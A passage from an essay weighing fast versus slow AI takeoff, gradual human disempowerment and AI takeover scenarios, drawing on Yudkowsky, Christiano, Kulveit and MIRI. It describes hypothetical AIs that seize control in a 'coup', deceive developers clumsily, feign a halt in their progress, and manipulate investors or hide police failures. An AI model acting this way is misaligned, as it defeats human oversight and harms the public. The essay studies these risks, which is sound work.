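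Yudkowsky won. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points. IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

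The result is weak evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so Christiano reckoned that the outcome should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by only about 10%, because both men thought that outcome more likely. Christiano also thought the bet had little bearing on their deeper disagreements. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a surprise there did not contradict his claim about crowded fields. Still, he had written that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

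The medal was also less of a leap than it sounded. Google's systems had reached silver standard a year earlier by solving four problems, though they needed experts to translate the problems and took two to three days. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems solved by both Google's and OpenAI's models were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Neither model solved the sixth, which was exceptionally difficult. The main advance was reliability, since the models had only one attempt and made no logical errors in those five proofs.

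In 2021 Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for near-term predictions about AI that would distinguish their views, and got few. In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu went further and argued that the doom story cannot be tested at all. They have a financial interest in people rejecting that story, because their company, Mechanize, works on automating labor.

Critics are partly right that Yudkowsky's view of takeoff is hard to test. His most confident claims concern what happens after AI far exceeds human ability, when nobody may be left to check them, and his view may predict little about the next benchmark. But he did name developments that would favor Christiano's view over his own, including the world economy doubling in four years and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model.

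### The evidence in late 2026

Recent evidence gives both sides some support. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves caution. Christiano can point out that AI is taking over research in stages that people can observe, before it is superhuman at everything, while Yudkowsky can point to how much Claude's share grew in six months.

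The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The group's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development by a large amount. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. These are forecasts, not observations of a jump, but a steady climb at this speed would leave the world little time to adapt.

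The economy has changed far less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." The GDP figures are total gains so far, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to grow by about 19% every year for four years.

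So far, Yudkowsky has been closer on economic output and Christiano on investment. In 2021 Christiano predicted that spending on AI and chips would expand hugely, perhaps to trillions of dollars, largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has fallen short of what Christiano described, but Furman expects the data center boom to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

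If superhuman AI arrives by 2028 and soon doubles world output within a year, there won't have been time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test, even if AI's abilities had climbed smoothly. A long delay before superhuman AI affected the economy could still leave room for the slower doubling. Data on output are therefore better evidence of how slowly companies and governments adopt AI than of whether its abilities will jump.

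### Whether speed changes the outcome

MIRI's argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, so it does not depend on Yudkowsky being right about sudden jumps. In their 2025 companion, he and Soares say that a fast takeoff is fairly likely but that "takeoff speed doesn’t affect the outcome." They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the journey, and they treat such thresholds as a reason to act early.

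One critic commenting on *The Problem* replied that three years with AIs of roughly human ability before superintelligence would make takeover look about three times less likely, because the importance of AI would be much more obvious by then and researchers would have capable AI help. Dividing MIRI's estimate of more than 90% by three leaves a risk of roughly 30%. That would still be terrible, but it would be hard to say the three years had no effect on the outcome.

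A defender of MIRI's statement doubted that anyone could reliably predict what would happen in such a window, and asked whether the window would change the conclusion that people should not build superintelligence. The critic thought it mattered even if the advice stayed the same. Someone who fears an invasion of the United States but does not know on which coast should not tell people that the enemy will land in the east, even if a larger army is the remedy either way.

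Slow progress does not remove the problem of the first critical try, as Yudkowsky's dragon story illustrates, but it can change the chance of succeeding on that try. Three more years would help if researchers used them to find methods that still worked on stronger AIs, and if companies waited for those methods. MIRI expects neither, so its claim that speed makes no difference depends on its belief that people would use the extra time badly.

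## Whether people would lose control by degrees first

A slow takeoff would give people more time to make AI safe, but it would also give firms and governments more time to learn to operate without people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control this way even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument starts by explaining why institutions treat people reasonably well today.

### Why institutions serve people

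According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need human work and thought to run. The authors consider this dependence the more important influence, and easy to overlook because it has always been there.

About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and about 70% of GDP is consumer spending. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and farmers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI did the work more cheaply, consumers would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might do those as well. Firms and workers who expect this may stop investing in human skills before AI can do the work, which would speed up the change.

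Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its streets with machines would lose much of its reason to keep citizens content. The paper compares such a state to those that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, although it still needed its citizens' work.

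Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, but one that AIs could spread would not need healthy human followers to survive. The authors' early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behavior can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

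### How the losses reinforce one another

Using one institution to correct another could still leave people with less control. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then afford what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also spend their growing profits to change laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. None of this requires an AI to seek power, since firms, officials and consumers would each have their own reasons to use AI more.

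Rising wealth could hide the change. Suppose people's income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years people are 2.4 times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to about a seventh of what it was. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that such a period might go fairly well for a long time. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy runs short and people have to compete with machines for it.

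### Whether people would protect themselves

Critics of the paper doubt that people with obedient AIs would let this happen. In an online exchange, one critic expected shareholders, directors and officials to ask AI advisers how each change would affect their own power, and to reject changes that would leave them with none. The critic thought selfishness would be enough to make them do this, even if they didn't cooperate or care about humanity.

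The authors answer that anyone who resists the pressure to hand over decisions will lose out to competitors who give in. A defender of the paper illustrated this with two rival teams, of which only the more powerful survives the week. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second tells its AI to do the same but keep the humans in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power.

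The critic replied that the second team's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and let people decide later how to use it. Keeping people alive would take few resources, since feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output today. If the team still had to solve alignment, it might fall a month behind and perhaps lose the race, but that would be a failure to align AI, not a gradual loss of control.

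Their disagreement depends on whether keeping people in charge is a one-time or a continuing cost. Suppose two firms start equal. If one pays a single cost of 10%, it stays at 90% of its rival's size. If human oversight instead cuts its growth from 10% a year to 8%, after 50 years it will be only 40% as large as its rival. The defender expects a continuing cost because checking that an AI is trustworthy might always be expensive, but neither side has measured the cost.

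Another critic pointed out that even if wages vanished, the AI companies' profits would still go to their human owners, so a few people could become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. This critic thought that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI was about ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI.

Duvenaud's counterexample is the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and watched industry grow, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. But they lost out to other people, who could own factories. The comparison holds only if AIs come to control property themselves or the state stops protecting human owners. Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his story. The critics therefore have a good case that some people would keep control, though that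 would not help the majority much.

The second critic also argued that a slow process leaves time to respond. People could study the problem as it developed and use powerful AI to solve it, whereas a sudden takeover would not give them that chance. This is convincing for the early years. Later, people might see the danger but have less power to act, because strikes don't work when employers don't need workers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track early signs, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make.

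### AIs between weak and deadly

A gradual loss of control can come first only if AIs spend some years able to replace people but unable to overpower them. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit says he thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning leaves little room for such AIs. He describes a way of thinking that sorts AIs into weak ones, which won't kill anyone but can't help solve alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects AI progress to be steep but without true jumps, and says that 13 of the numbered points in *AGI Ruin* depend at least partly on a jump.

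If he is right, some AIs will try to deceive people but do it badly. While training a model, developers could keep testing it on tasks that invite deception and stop if they notice clumsy attempts, so they would probably get more than one try at alignment.

One commenter objected that an AI might go from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would be continuous but of no practical help. Kulveit answered that developers could halt the training partway. Another commenter replied that an AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about the human level.

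The first commenter also argued that many of Yudkowsky's points still hold if takeoff is slow. Yudkowsky claims that AI will become able to kill everyone before it becomes able to help people prevent that, and this could be true even if progress is steady.

Kulveit does not think continuity makes people safe. *Continuity Assumptions* already described a world in which developers align individual AIs almost perfectly and people still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on. So his criticism of Yudkowsky makes a sudden catastrophe seem less likely but leaves a gradual one possible.

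### Christiano's slide and coup

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual loss of control in its first half and a sudden collapse in its second. The gradual loss happens because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to measure whether an AI has helped Bob decide if he should. An AI told to reduce complaints about the police might hide police failures. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence.

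People would fix such problems for a while, until the system became too complex for them to understand. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The gradual loss of control Christiano describes resembles the later forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, but his assumes that developers have failed to make AIs try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeeded. The gradual loss in Christiano's account can also turn rapidly into the collapse, which would make it the beginning of a takeover rather than an alternative to one.

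In 2021 he told Filan that people might be unable to reverse course. Once they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

The next year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI might well take control in an abrupt "coup" (agreement 7). He added that letting AIs control military robots might bring a coup forward, but probably by less than a year compared with using AI only for research. He therefore disputes Yudkowsky's account of what leads to takeover, in which a single extraordinary AI appears in an ordinary world, more than he disputes that the takeover itself could be abrupt.

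### Handing over the keys

The MIRI essay *Takeover Not Required*, which gives only its author's views, links the two forecasts more closely. It argues that a superintelligence would not need to seize power grids or financial systems. People would already have connected it to them, because the most capable AI is also the most useful one.

The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day and makes far more money, so the careful firm loses the market even though it keeps control of its AI.

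The example assumes that checking rarely prevents an expensive mistake. A firm that caught one ruinous trade by checking might outlast its faster rival, and regulators could require both to check. The essay's argument is therefore strongest where AI is already very reliable and people would have the least reason to distrust it.

Withdrawing the AI would be even harder. If a hospital saved 100 patients a week before it used AI and saves 200 with it, removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die each week. The essay also cites an example from 1931, when the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes to honor Thomas Edison after his death. Critics warned of lost output and danger to life, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. A government that wanted to switch off AI for days would also have to convince the public and other governments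 that the threat was real.

Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same competitive pressure, but they argue that dependence on AI could itself end human control. In the essay, growing dependence gives a misaligned superintelligence the resources it needs for a decisive takeover.

### What Yudkowsky's arguments imply

Readers have to infer from Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments how they would judge gradual disempowerment. They could accept that AI would weaken people's hold on institutions and still expect a takeover to come first. MIRI expects AI to go quickly from human level to superintelligence, which would leave little time for the economy and the state to stop needing people.

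If regulation also held weaker AIs back, as Yudkowsky expected in 2021, people would still hold most jobs and offices when a superintelligence arrived. *Takeover Not Required* also ends in a takeover, but it expects much wider adoption of AI beforehand.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes a similar view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers align AI with its users. Yudkowsky expects something more dramatic to go wrong first, because he doesn't expect developers to solve alignment in time.

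### Which would come first

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on alignment. Let *d* be the annual chance of a decisive takeover, and *g* the annual chance that the gradual loss of influence becomes irreversible. If both chances stay constant and only one of the two events can happen in a given year, takeover comes first with probability *d*/(*d* + *g*). The numbers below are illustrative and are not anyone's estimates.

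| Yearly chance of takeover (*d*) | Yearly chance of an irreversible slide (*g*) | Chance that takeover comes first | Chance that neither happens within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 35% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 54% |

The first row is closest to Yudkowsky's view. The last row might describe a world where alignment mostly works, so takeover is unlikely in any one year but the pressure to replace people continues. Someone could therefore accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about institutions and still expect a takeover first, because they are more pessimistic about alignment.

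In reality, the chances would not stay constant. Better institutions could lower *g*, and a long halt in AI development could lower both chances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The most important omission is that handing power to AIs makes a takeover easier. Suppose *d* starts at 1%, as in the last row, but rises one percentage point each year as AIs gain control of more companies and weapons, while *g* stays at 5%. The chance that takeover comes first is then about 57% instead of 17%. Christiano's remark about military robots suggests a smaller effect, since he thought arming AIs would bring a coup forward by less than a year.

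Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100, from either sudden or gradual causes. In the future he considers most likely, people are partly disempowered by degrees, and then either fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover.
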